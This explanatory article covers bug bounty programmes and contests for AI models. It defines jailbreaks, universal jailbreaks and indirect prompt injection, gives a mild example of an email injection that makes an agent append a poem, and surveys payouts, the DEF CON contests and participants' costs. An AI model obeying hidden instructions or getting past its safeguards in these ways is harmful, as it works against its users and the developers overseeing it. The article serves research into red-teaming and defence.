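# Who takes part in bug bounties for AI models, and how much they find

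## What is a bug bounty for an AI model?

A bug bounty programme is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of specified faults. Software companies have run such programmes since the 1990s, mostly to learn about security holes before criminals do. Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now pay for reports of faults in how the models behave, such as answers a model should have refused to give or actions it should not have taken on a user's behalf. A searcher is anyone who looks for such faults in the hope of a reward, with or without AI tools. This work is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

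### From published rules to a fix

A company starts a programme by publishing rules that name the products outsiders may test, the faults it will pay for and the range of rewards. The rules usually include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle reports and rewards.

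Participants then search for faults, and they normally earn nothing for hours that turn up none. Anyone who finds a fault writes a report detailed enough for a stranger to reproduce it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pays nothing under its security bounty for a report without that detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a repair depends on knowing the model, its version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems had, at best, a set field for the model's name and left the rest to free text.

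Staff then triage the incoming reports, which means checking, sorting and grading them. They also look for duplicates, meaning valid reports of a failure someone else has already reported. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a fault. Payment and repair come after grading, and the searcher may also want to publish the finding. In the rules of its security bounty on Bugcrowd, OpenAI asks searchers not to disclose their findings until it gives permission, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

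In a bug bounty for ordinary software, a searcher might report steps that make an online shop show one customer's invoice to another. A triager repeats the steps and sees the same invoice. A programmer then finds that the code lacks a check and adds it. The leak stops, and everyone agrees that there was one bug.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Suppose a cookery company forbids its assistant to give out dessert recipes. A user who finds a wording that gets a recipe for lemon tart has jailbroken the assistant. If the same wording also works for nearly every other dessert, the user has a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) contrasts this with a narrow jailbreak, which depends on the particulars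 of one question or context. Breadth matters because serious harm often takes several steps, and a broad method is more likely to help with all of them.

Indirect prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as opening web pages or sending email. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, which includes a stranger's message with a hidden line telling AI systems to finish with a poem about penguins. If the summary ends with a poem, the injection has worked. The user is the victim of this attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to make the safeguard fail.

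### How a model failure differs from a bug

The invoice leak appears every time someone repeats the steps. A language model, however, usually picks its words partly by chance, so an input that gets past a safeguard once may fail the next time. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, addresses this by counting the hijacking of an agent only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This spares triagers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes failures an attacker could still use. An injection that works 10% of the time would not count, yet an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

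A model's weakness is also spread through the very large set of numbers that training produced, whereas the shop's missing check belongs at a particular place in the code. People can trigger the model's weakness with any number of wordings. If the company blocks the wording in the report, a slightly different one may still get the tart recipe from the cookery assistant.

So a fix may be partial. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Fable 5, a model it had switched off after the US government restricted its export over a reported jailbreak. The company had added a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". That is probably a good result for a model safeguard, but the invoice leak would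 not count as repaired if one customer in two hundred still saw a stranger's invoice.

The repair also causes the model to refuse some harmless requests. In an account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifier blocks so that it is more likely to catch harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so more people with innocent requests get a refusal.

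It can even be unclear whether anything went wrong. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, the lemon tart is a flaw only because the company has forbidden desserts. Similarly, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, so it does not count getting Claude to reveal them as a cybersecurity failure.

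How serious a model's failure is depends on whether other tools can already do the same thing. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious hole in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the hole then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the hole.

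The Fable 5 affair shows that informed people can disagree widely about whether a jailbreak has occurred. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* gives the view of Katie Moussouris, one of the founders of bug bounty programmes, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the export restriction. She judged that the researchers had done standard defensive work and had not jailbroken the model.

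Software has these problems too. Some bugs appear only intermittently, and Anthropic's security rules exclude certain side effects of a setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, because the user chose the setting. AI models differ from software only in degree, but the difference becomes large when someone tries to count flaws.

### What counts as one failure

In software, flaws that a single repair would fix usually count as one bug. Anthropic pays a single bounty when one underlying issue causes several vulnerabilities. In May 2026 it also warned searchers that it would probably close new reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates if a broader repair, already under way, would cover them.

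This rule is hard to apply to AI models. Suppose three searchers each send the cookery company three wordings that produce desserts. If the company retrains its assistant and all nine stop working, there was perhaps one failure. If only seven stop working, there may have been two failures, three, or a single one that the retraining partly fixed. The same wordings may also work on four other companies' assistants, and it is unclear whether that counts as one failure or five. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many systems at once, and that the finder then has to report to each developer separately.

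OpenAI gave much the same reason for excluding such reports from its security bounty, saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Developers that do pay for jailbreaks address this problem by setting a test. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to all ten listed questions about biological and chemical dangers, which gave a clear pass mark, at least for a single entry.

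HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers a contest with eight levels, in which Anthropic paid four teams. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with what HackerOne calls a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The contest produced four results if we count teams, or 18 if we count jailbreaks and assume the last two teams needed a new one at each level. Both counts are defensible, so when a company announces how many failures its programme found, it is worth asking what it counted.

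### Public programmes, gated programmes and prize competitions

Public programmes are open to anyone, while gated programmes admit only people who have been invited or whose applications have been accepted. Prize competitions have a closing date and a fixed pot of money, so what one contestant earns depends partly on how the others do.

OpenAI runs both a public and a gated programme. Its public Safety Bug Bounty covers, among other things, hijacked agents and leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns for those, and in July 2026 it turned one of them into a continuing programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who finds a universal jailbreak of an OpenAI model therefore generally can't be paid for it unless they have been admitted to the gated programme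 and the jailbreak concerns biology.

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for their developers, is currently running a competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Black challenge. It offers $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

| Arrangement | Example | Does it pay for jailbreaks? |
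|---|---|---|
| Public programme | Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI) | No |
| Gated programme | Bio Bounty Program (OpenAI) | Yes: $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, and sometimes less for a partial one |
| Prize competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Black (Kahn) | Its subject is indirect prompt injection |

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a public programme called 0DIN that pays for jailbreaks. It invites researchers, developers and "tech enthusiasts" to look for weaknesses in other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's. 0DIN's *Program Scope* has one category for jailbreaks, which affect only a model's output, and another for injections that make an application read, change or run something without authorisation. Rewards range from $500 to $15,000, according to terms that 0DIN updated in October 2026. Unlike OpenAI, Mozilla pays to learn about failures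 that somebody else has to repair.

### A short history

Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered rewards for bugs in 1995, and large software companies adopted the practice over the next two decades. AI developers at first copied it unchanged. OpenAI opened its first bounty on 11 April 2023, through Bugcrowd, offering $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in its systems but nothing for jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2023). By November 2026, it had raised its top reward to $172,000, for exceptional critical security findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

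Anthropic was early among developers in paying people to find failures in the model itself, starting with an invite-only programme. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes that programme, which rewarded reports of model safety issues, and adds an offer of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) dates the offer to 8 August 2024.

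The idea spread slowly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared seven developers and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks at only one, Anthropic. Google's programme for abuse of its AI products excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security. That month OpenAI opened applications for its first bounty on universal jailbreaks, for its ChatGPT agent. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had ongoing gated programmes, with top rewards for a universal jailbreak of $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI.

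Anthropic has also opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), from the security blog El lado del mal, described it as a bounty. Anthropic did not mention payment when it announced the channel, so it may not be one.

### Yield and coverage

Two measures describe how well a programme does. Yield is the number of valid finds per unit of effort, where the unit may be an attempt, an hour, a participant or a dollar. Coverage is the share of the failures present, or of their total importance, that the programme has found. A programme can do very well on yield and badly on coverage:

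- A model has 1,000 distinct failures.
- Searchers spend 50 hours on it and find 100 of them.
- The yield is 100 ÷ 50 = 2 finds per hour, and the coverage is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%.

Suppose a sturdier model has only ten failures, and searchers find nine of them in 900 hours. The yield drops to one find per 100 hours, while coverage rises to 90%. The first programme would look more impressive, but it leaves 900 failures undiscovered.

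Weighting failures by importance can change the result again. In Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, each band is several times more serious than the one below. If the factor is five, a critical failure, which is three bands above a low one, counts 5³ = 125 times as much. A programme that finds 99 low-grade failures and misses one critical failure has then found 99% of the failures by number, but about 44% by importance (99 ÷ (99 + 125)).

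A company can calculate yield from its own records once it has decided what counts as a find. To calculate coverage, it would also need to know how many failures nobody has reported, and no company has that number.

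## Who takes part, and what does it cost them?

Most of what researchers know about people who take part in bug bounties comes from those who hunt for ordinary software bugs. For AI models, there are interviews with early jailbreakers and records from a few public contests. There appears to be no survey of the people who enter AI developers' own programmes, so their characteristics have to be inferred from these other groups.

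### Hunters of software bugs

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) combines two surveys with interviews. In the first survey, 56 hunters listed everything that drew them to bug bounties or put them off. In the second, another 159 rated the 54 factors from those lists. The researchers also interviewed 24 people from the two groups. They recruited through social media, mailing lists and hunters' chat channels, and for the second survey they also wrote to 586 people who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020. The sample therefore leans towards people who had already found something, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't.

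Of the 159 raters, 147 were men and two were women, and 124 were under 30. The most common home regions were South Asia (64 people), Europe (23) and North America (22). A third of the raters had no education beyond high school, and 52 of the 159 said they had found at least 100 bugs.

Most of them did this as a side job. Some 87 spent no more than ten hours a week on it, and 16 spent 30 hours or more. Their yearly income from bounties was usually modest. Of the 115 who reported it, 33 earned less than $1,000, 57 earned at least $1,000 but less than $30,000, and 12 earned at least $75,000.

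The researchers ranked the hunters' motives by giving each a "worth", π, such that the probability of a hunter preferring motive *j* to motive *k* is πⱼ ÷ (πⱼ + πₖ). Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would thus put money above reputation about 80% of the time (0.191 ÷ 0.239), but above learning only about 53% (0.191 ÷ 0.361).

Money is the main motive, but only by a small margin. A programme with small rewards may still attract people who want to learn, if it gives them something to learn from. Of the 24 interviewees, 18 said they studied other hunters' published reports, which is impossible when a programme keeps its reports secret.

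When choosing between programmes, the hunters gave more weight to scope (the products and kinds of fault that the rules cover) than to the size of the reward. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. One sought out programmes that paid nothing, saying that bugs were easier to find there.

### People who attack language models

The early jailbreakers were a different group. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people posting most actively about jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. This is a sensible way to study a small new scene, though it tends to reach people who know each other. Only four of the 12 people they approached who were not men agreed to talk.

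The interviewees' jobs ranged from research scientist and penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems) to artist, game designer and inventory keeper at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and at least two had no education beyond high school. Most of the non-professionals said an attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

Most of them did it in their own time, mainly because they were curious, enjoyed it or worried about what the models might do. Some did it for their jobs, some liked the attention on social media, and one wanted to be hired to do it.

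Jailbreakers may still care about money. The interviews took place before OpenAI opened its first bounty, so the researchers were talking to people who were already willing to work for nothing. A reward might attract others. It might also persuade the same people to report jailbreaks privately. Many jailbreaks still end up on social media, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Attacking a chatbot takes less technical knowledge than attacking a website, because the attacker can do it in plain English. Inie and colleagues describe a user study with 92 participants in which people with no special training managed to jailbreak models, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often. Many more people could therefore search for flaws in AI models than in software, though few of them may know that they could be paid for it.

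### The DEF CON contests

DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, has hosted two large public contests on language models. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers over two and a half days, according to the organisers' Business Wire statement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 set challenges as they could, on laptops the organisers supplied. They exchanged an average of about 73 messages each with the models, counting the models' replies.

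Many participants were convention-goers who had queued to get in, but the organisers also tried to bring in a wider range of people. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record that the non-profit SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states. The community organisation Black Tech Street brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic neighbourhood in Tulsa.

Almost no one took part for the money. The three top scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500, and no one else won a prize. Together, the cards were worth roughly $6 per participant. The winner, a computer science student at Stanford, said he found it "just really fun".

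The challenges were also short and well defined. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports 2,702 submissions. Judges accepted 76% of those that showed faulty mathematics, 61% of those with geographic misinformation and 45% of those with legal misinformation. The event showed that organisers can get thousands of people to try a set task for under an hour when the equipment is free and there is a queue to join, but a standing bounty programme requires much more from participants.

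The 2024 contest was closer to a real bounty. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports on a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000, or about $15 per participant.

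The judges wanted evidence that OLMo systematically failed to behave as documented. Many participants instead sent in single prompts that had produced a bad answer, as they might report a software bug. During the first day, the judges therefore introduced two reward levels, $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure.

The small rewards helped to keep at least one person participating. A security engineer who had grown frustrated when the judges rejected his single jailbreaks began to earn $50 rewards, and later learned to demonstrate broader failures. He finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small rewards. But these rewards also made it worthwhile to produce jailbreaks in bulk at $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for single ones.

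### An online contest in 2025

In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking, ran a ten-day online contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11.

The 217 players who solved at least one challenge usually solved most of them, with a median of ten. Half had their first success within about 19 minutes of opening their first challenge. The last challenge was much harder, and 74 of the 170 players who opened it solved it. The contest probably makes searching a live model look quicker and more rewarding than it is, because the puzzles had known answers, while someone searching a live model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

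### From hearing about a programme to being paid

Before a searcher earns anything, they have to hear about the programme, register or apply, try, submit a report and convince the judges. People drop out at every stage. The three contests provide numbers for some of the stages:

| Stage | DEF CON 2023 | DEF CON 2024 | Online contest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Not given | Not given | 504 people |
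| Took part | 2,244 people | 495 people | At least 217 people |
| Submitted | 2,702 submissions | 200 reports | 1,772 correct answers |
| Received money or a prize | 3 people | $7,400 in total | Not given |
| Source | Business Wire and ITPro Today | McGregor and colleagues | Bozdemir and colleagues |

The figures switch from people to submissions halfway down, so it is hard to say what share of participants reached each stage. At DEF CON in 2024, at most 40% of participants submitted a report (200 reports ÷ 495 participants), and the true share must be lower because some people, including the security engineer, submitted several.

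The 2025 figures have a different gap. Bozdemir and colleagues count people as active only if they solved a challenge, so the 287 of 504 registrants who solved none may include both people who tried for hours and people who forgot they had signed up. An organiser would want to know how many were in each group, since clearer instructions might help the first but would not help the second.

Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about the existing channels for reporting them, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Most ordinary users presumably don't know about these channels either. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that developers advertise their programmes inside the chatbot.

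A count of rewards reveals little by itself, because a low count can have several explanations. The same post found that OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also considers that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay.

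To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many people had searched. Six rewards would be reassuring if 10,000 people had searched seriously, but alarming if only a dozen had. Organisers can count the people who take part in a contest. This is harder in a standing programme, because people who search and find nothing have no reason to tell the company.

### What a searcher gives up

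People who take part give up time, money, privacy and other paid work, and they take on legal risk. Before they start searching, they have to learn how the system works and what the company will pay for. Two of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said it had taken them years to build the skills they needed. A chatbot is easier to start on, but the rules for testing one can be harder to understand. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the 2024 prize for best single submission recalls being confused about what the judges counted as a flaw until talking to an organiser and doing some background reading.

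Part of the system may also be hidden from participants. OLMo came with a separate safety filter, and the organisers discovered while processing reports that they had set it more permissively than intended. Participants were not told how the filter and the model worked together. Outsiders have to guess at such details, which a company can look up.

Hunters then have to search for bugs, which is usually the largest burden and earns them nothing if they fail. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues about going days or even weeks without finding a bug, and called it "kind of depressing". Hunters who do find bugs can still earn a very low hourly wage. For example, a hunter who worked five hours a week for 50 weeks and earned $1,000 would make $4 an hour. Five of the 24 interviewees said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full-time, and four kept a full-time job outside bug bounties for a stable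 income.

Access to the model can also cost money. At DEF CON the organisers provided the computers and the models, but most participants had to travel to Las Vegas. At home, a searcher may need a subscription or may have to pay for each query. The cost rises when judges want statistics, because the searcher has to run each prompt many times. If a searcher tests 20 prompts 25 times each at ten cents a run, the 500 runs cost $50, which would use up all of the smaller reward at the 2024 contest.

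Writing the report takes longer than one might expect. The prize-winner in CSET's account first submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges said the report had great potential but needed 20 prompts for the larger reward, so the winner wrote 12 more, on a model that was slow to respond. McGregor and colleagues liken assessing each report to a small peer review, and they sent most reports back at the first stage.

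Reporting forms vary widely in length. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. A longer form can speed up triage, but it can also discourage busy people from reporting. Reporting a flaw shared by several companies' models takes more work, because each company has its own form.

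Searchers then wait for a response, and poor responsiveness was the most important challenge in Akgul and colleagues' survey, just ahead of disappointing decisions on rewards. Some interviewees had never received a reply. Others had waited for a payment or seen the company lower a bug's severity rating. Two said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument about scope.

At DEF CON in 2024, the judges sat in the same room as the entrants and could explain their decisions in person. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without this. An online programme with thousands of entrants could not easily do the same.

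A searcher may do all this work and still earn nothing because somebody else reported the failure first. If the reward is $500 and there is a 40% chance that someone has already reported the failure, the expected reward is $300. Some of the software hunters blamed duplicates on companies leaving old bugs unrepaired, and three said they could avoid duplicates by ignoring the easiest bugs. Searchers of AI models also worry that a company may count two different jailbreaks as the same failure.

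Loss of privacy is a smaller burden for most people, though it can matter a lot to someone whose employer would disapprove. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accepted anonymous reports. Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets people create and download a report without identifying themselves. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, so it should also make reporting less work. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more.

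### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing someone else's system without permission can get a person sued or prosecuted, so programme rules usually include a safe harbour. Of the 24 bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 said programmes without one were risky, and six of them would not consider joining such a programme. Eight of the 24 recalled cases of hunters facing legal action.

In the survey, hunters rated safe harbour fairly highly as a benefit of bug bounties, but they put legal threats second from bottom among the challenges. One explanation is that safe harbour works, so people in programmes that offer it have little to fear. Another is that the people most afraid of legal threats never became bug hunters and so never answered the survey. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell from the survey how many people legal risk keeps out.

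A promise not to sue protects someone testing an AI model less, because the model usually runs on the company's own computers and the tester reaches it through an account that the company can close. Attempts to jailbreak a model may look just like the abuse that the company is trying to stop. Losing the account could be a serious problem for a programmer who also uses it for work, even if the company never threatens legal action. To remove this risk, the company would have to promise to leave good-faith testers' accounts open, or to restore them quickly if it closes them by mistake.

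McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testers even when the developer has no formal programme, citing *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, 2024). Two years later Longpre and colleagues still described protections for good-faith researchers as essential. They also warned that better reporting systems would not settle the difficult questions about researchers' liability.

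Developers usually attach their safe-harbour promises to the rules of a particular programme. This works well enough for ordinary security holes that the rules cover, but less well for jailbreaks, which OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes. People who test for jailbreaks without a place in the gated programme may be the most likely to need a safe harbour, but they may not have one, depending on how OpenAI has worded its promise.

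Searchers also face legal risks that no company's promises can remove. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, it may be a crime to keep the image or submit it as evidence. A well-meaning searcher could therefore commit an offence by following the usual advice to document everything. Few of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues studied came with any guidance on this.

### Who is missing, and does it matter?

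Women are the group most obviously missing from the surveys, with only two among the 159 bug hunters who rated their motives. Of those hunters, 40% lived in South Asia, but both DEF CON contests took place in Las Vegas. An online programme saves entrants the air fare, but language can still be a barrier. CSET's prize-winner recalls that on the second day of the 2024 contest, the organisers began to require reports in English because the judges had struggled to assess samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

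That rule shows that a more varied group of searchers also needs people who can judge what they find. McGregor and colleagues suspect they managed to assess all 200 reports partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. They had to ask legal experts about some reports, and they found that material taboo in one country may be acceptable in another. A company that invited doctors, lawyers and speakers of 30 languages to test its model would need judges with matching expertise and languages.

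The best evidence that participants' backgrounds affect what they find comes from two people at the same contest. Most participants, including the security engineer, tried to get past OLMo's safeguards. A participant with experience in policy research noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse using the model for legal advice. She or he then showed that the model gave such advice readily and sometimes got it wrong, and the Allen Institute changed the documentation as a result. This failure might well have gone unreported if all the participants had been security engineers.

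This case is suggestive, but it involves only two people, and the policy researcher may just have been more imaginative. Finding the failure also didn't require a lawyer. The prize-winner in CSET's account, who also reported bad legal advice, started with errors that took close reading to confirm, then switched to a kind that was easier to recognise. A lawyer might have spotted subtler mistakes, and the prize-winner thinks developers will need panels of lawyers to test legal advice properly.

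Organisers have also tried to include people whom the systems might harm. This was the reason for sponsoring students and community groups in 2023. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, took a similar interest in November 2024, when it held a contest that tested models for social discrimination. DEF CON was an important influence on that contest, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). People probably notice insults and stereotypes about their own group that others would miss. The two events show that the organisers believed this, but neither was set up to test it.

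A proper test would give two differently recruited groups the same model, rules and time, and compare what each found that the other missed. The 2023 contest came close, because the sponsored students and the convention-goers used the same equipment and attempted the same challenges. But the results reported by Business Wire and ITPro Today combine all the participants. Separate figures would still have understated the difference between the groups, because the organisers chose in advance the 21 kinds of failure to look for.

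## When is searching worth the cost, and does inviting more people help?

Anyone deciding whether to join a bounty programme has to weigh these costs against a reward that somebody else may win. The chance of winning depends on how many others search, and they face the same decision. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this problem, with bug bounties as one of its examples. The model shows who will search and why even a very large crowd may fail to find a fault.

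### The cost threshold

In the model, a company invites n people to look for a single fault and offers a prize of V. Each person decides whether to search. Searching costs each of them a different amount, which is private, but everyone knows F(c), the share of people whose cost is c or lower. Each searcher finds the fault with probability q, whether or not others find it. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, wins the whole prize.

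A person's chance of winning depends on q and on what the others do, but not on their own cost. So if searching is worthwhile for someone who gives up $300 to do it, it is also worthwhile for anyone who gives up less. Everyone therefore searches if their cost is below a certain level and stays out if it is above. That level is the cost threshold, c*, and four steps lead to a formula for it:

- Each invited person searches with probability F(c*), and so finds the fault with probability qF(c*).
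- All n people fail with probability (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ, so somebody succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ.
- On average, nF(c*) people search. They all have the same chance of winning, which is the probability of success divided by nF(c*).
- Someone whose cost is exactly c* just breaks even on average, so c* equals V multiplied by that chance.

This gives:

c* = V × [1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ] ÷ (nF(c*))

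The threshold appears on both sides because it determines how many people search, which determines how much a search is worth. A higher threshold brings in more rivals and lowers everyone's expected reward, so the two sides are equal at only one common threshold.

The formula also implies a minimum prize. A searcher's expected reward is highest when they have no rivals, and it is then qV. If qV is no higher than the lowest cost in the crowd, nobody searches. For example, if a searcher has a 5% chance of finding a fault, a $1,000 prize for it is worth at most $50 to them. Few people would read the rules, attack the model and write a report for $50 unless they enjoyed the work.

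### How much can a larger crowd find?

Gersbach and colleagues work through an example with V = 1, q = 1/2 and search costs spread evenly between 1/4 and 5/4. If one unit is $1,000, the prize is $1,000, costs run from $250 to $1,250, and a searcher without rivals would win $500 on average.

| People invited | Cost threshold | Average number who search | Chance that someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
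| 10 | $378 | 1.28 | 48.4% |
| 100 | $277 | 2.67 | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | $253 | 3.12 | 79.0% |
| Unlimited | $250 | 3.19 | 79.7% |

Inviting 1,000 people instead of ten adds fewer than two searchers. The company pays out at most $1,000, and every searcher gives up at least $250. Since people search only if they expect to cover their costs, the prize can cover the costs of at most four searchers. The actual limit is a little lower because the company pays nothing when nobody finds the fault.

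With an unlimited crowd, the average number of searchers, κ, satisfies κc₀ = V(1 − exp(−qκ)), where c₀ is the lowest cost in the crowd. The chance of success is 1 − exp(−qκ). It follows that the highest achievable chance of success depends on just one number, qV ÷ c₀, which compares what a searcher without rivals would expect to win with the lowest cost:

| qV ÷ c₀ | Highest achievable chance of success |
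|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 (the example above) | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 98% |

Gersbach and colleagues do not tabulate this, but it helps in judging a real prize. Doubling the prize in the example to $2,000 doubles the ratio to 4 and raises the limit to about 98%. If the fault is five times harder to find (q = 0.1), the prize must be five times as large, or $5,000, to keep the limit at 80%, and nobody searches until the prize exceeds $2,500 (V = 2.5).

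A company can therefore improve its chances by raising the prize or by inviting more people. By the same formula, ten people competing for $2,000 would find the fault 79.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as an unlimited crowd competing for $1,000. But the company would pay an average of about $1,590 in total to the ten people and about $800 to the crowd. The crowd is cheaper because it includes more people with low costs, although the model leaves out the expense of running a programme for so many people.

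### Searchers who need no payment

The limit disappears if some people have no net cost because their enjoyment or gain in reputation makes up for what they give up. In a second version of the example, costs are spread evenly between zero and $1,000. The chance of success is then 77.7% with ten people invited, 99.4% with 100 and 99.99% with 1,000. The threshold still falls as the crowd grows, but the number of people below it keeps rising, so about three of the ten search, ten of the 100 and 32 of the 1,000.

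The lowest cost doesn't have to be zero for this to work. If it were $10 in the first example, the ratio would be 50, and an unlimited crowd would have a negligible chance of failure. A company mainly needs its crowd to include enough people whose costs are small compared with qV.

Language models probably have more people who enjoy looking for faults than most software does, since many of the early jailbreakers worked for nothing. However, the cost as modelled here covers reporting a fault as well as finding it, and far fewer people enjoy running a prompt 25 times and filling in a form. Somebody who would happily spend a weekend breaking a chatbot may not want to apply to a gated programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement first, so a company could still be short of people willing to report what they find.

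### When inviting more people lowers success

Each new invitation adds a possible searcher but also discourages the others from searching. Usually the first effect is larger, but Gersbach and colleagues found exceptions. In one, nearly everyone's cost of searching is close to the value of the prize. If the prize is $1,000, costs range from zero to $1,000, but 88% of people have costs above $900. Anyone who searches is certain to find the fault (q = 1).

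Inviting four people instead of two lowers the threshold from $915 to $883 and the chance of success from 31.1% to 29.2%. The threshold falls by less than 4%, but so many people have costs in that narrow range that each person's probability of searching halves, from 17% to 8%. The average number of searchers falls slightly, from 0.34 to 0.33. The company would have to invite nine people to do better than with two.

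A very generous prize can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, search costs are spread evenly up to $1,000 and the prize is $1,999, so if two people are invited, each is almost certain to search. Inviting four people instead of two lowers the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.2%.

These losses are small, and they depend on the fault being easy to find. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if q is low enough, inviting more people always helps, whatever the prize. Their proof implies that any q below 50% is low enough when costs are spread evenly from zero upwards. When costs are bunched as in the first exception, q has to be below about 5%. For most cost distributions, the chance of success also starts to rise again once the crowd is large enough. A developer looking for a universal jailbreak that its own testing missed probably doesn't need to worry about this effect,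 because q is likely to be low.

Testers who search regardless of the reward can discourage outsiders in the same way. Suppose the company in the first exception has invited two outsiders and adds an expert who always searches, has an 11% chance of finding the fault and competes for the prize on equal terms. The chance of success falls from 31.1% to 29.2%, the same drop as inviting a third outsider would cause. An expert who was certain to find the fault would raise it to 100%. A mediocre internal team can therefore lower the chance of finding a fault if outsiders know about it and decide that searching is no longer worthwhile.

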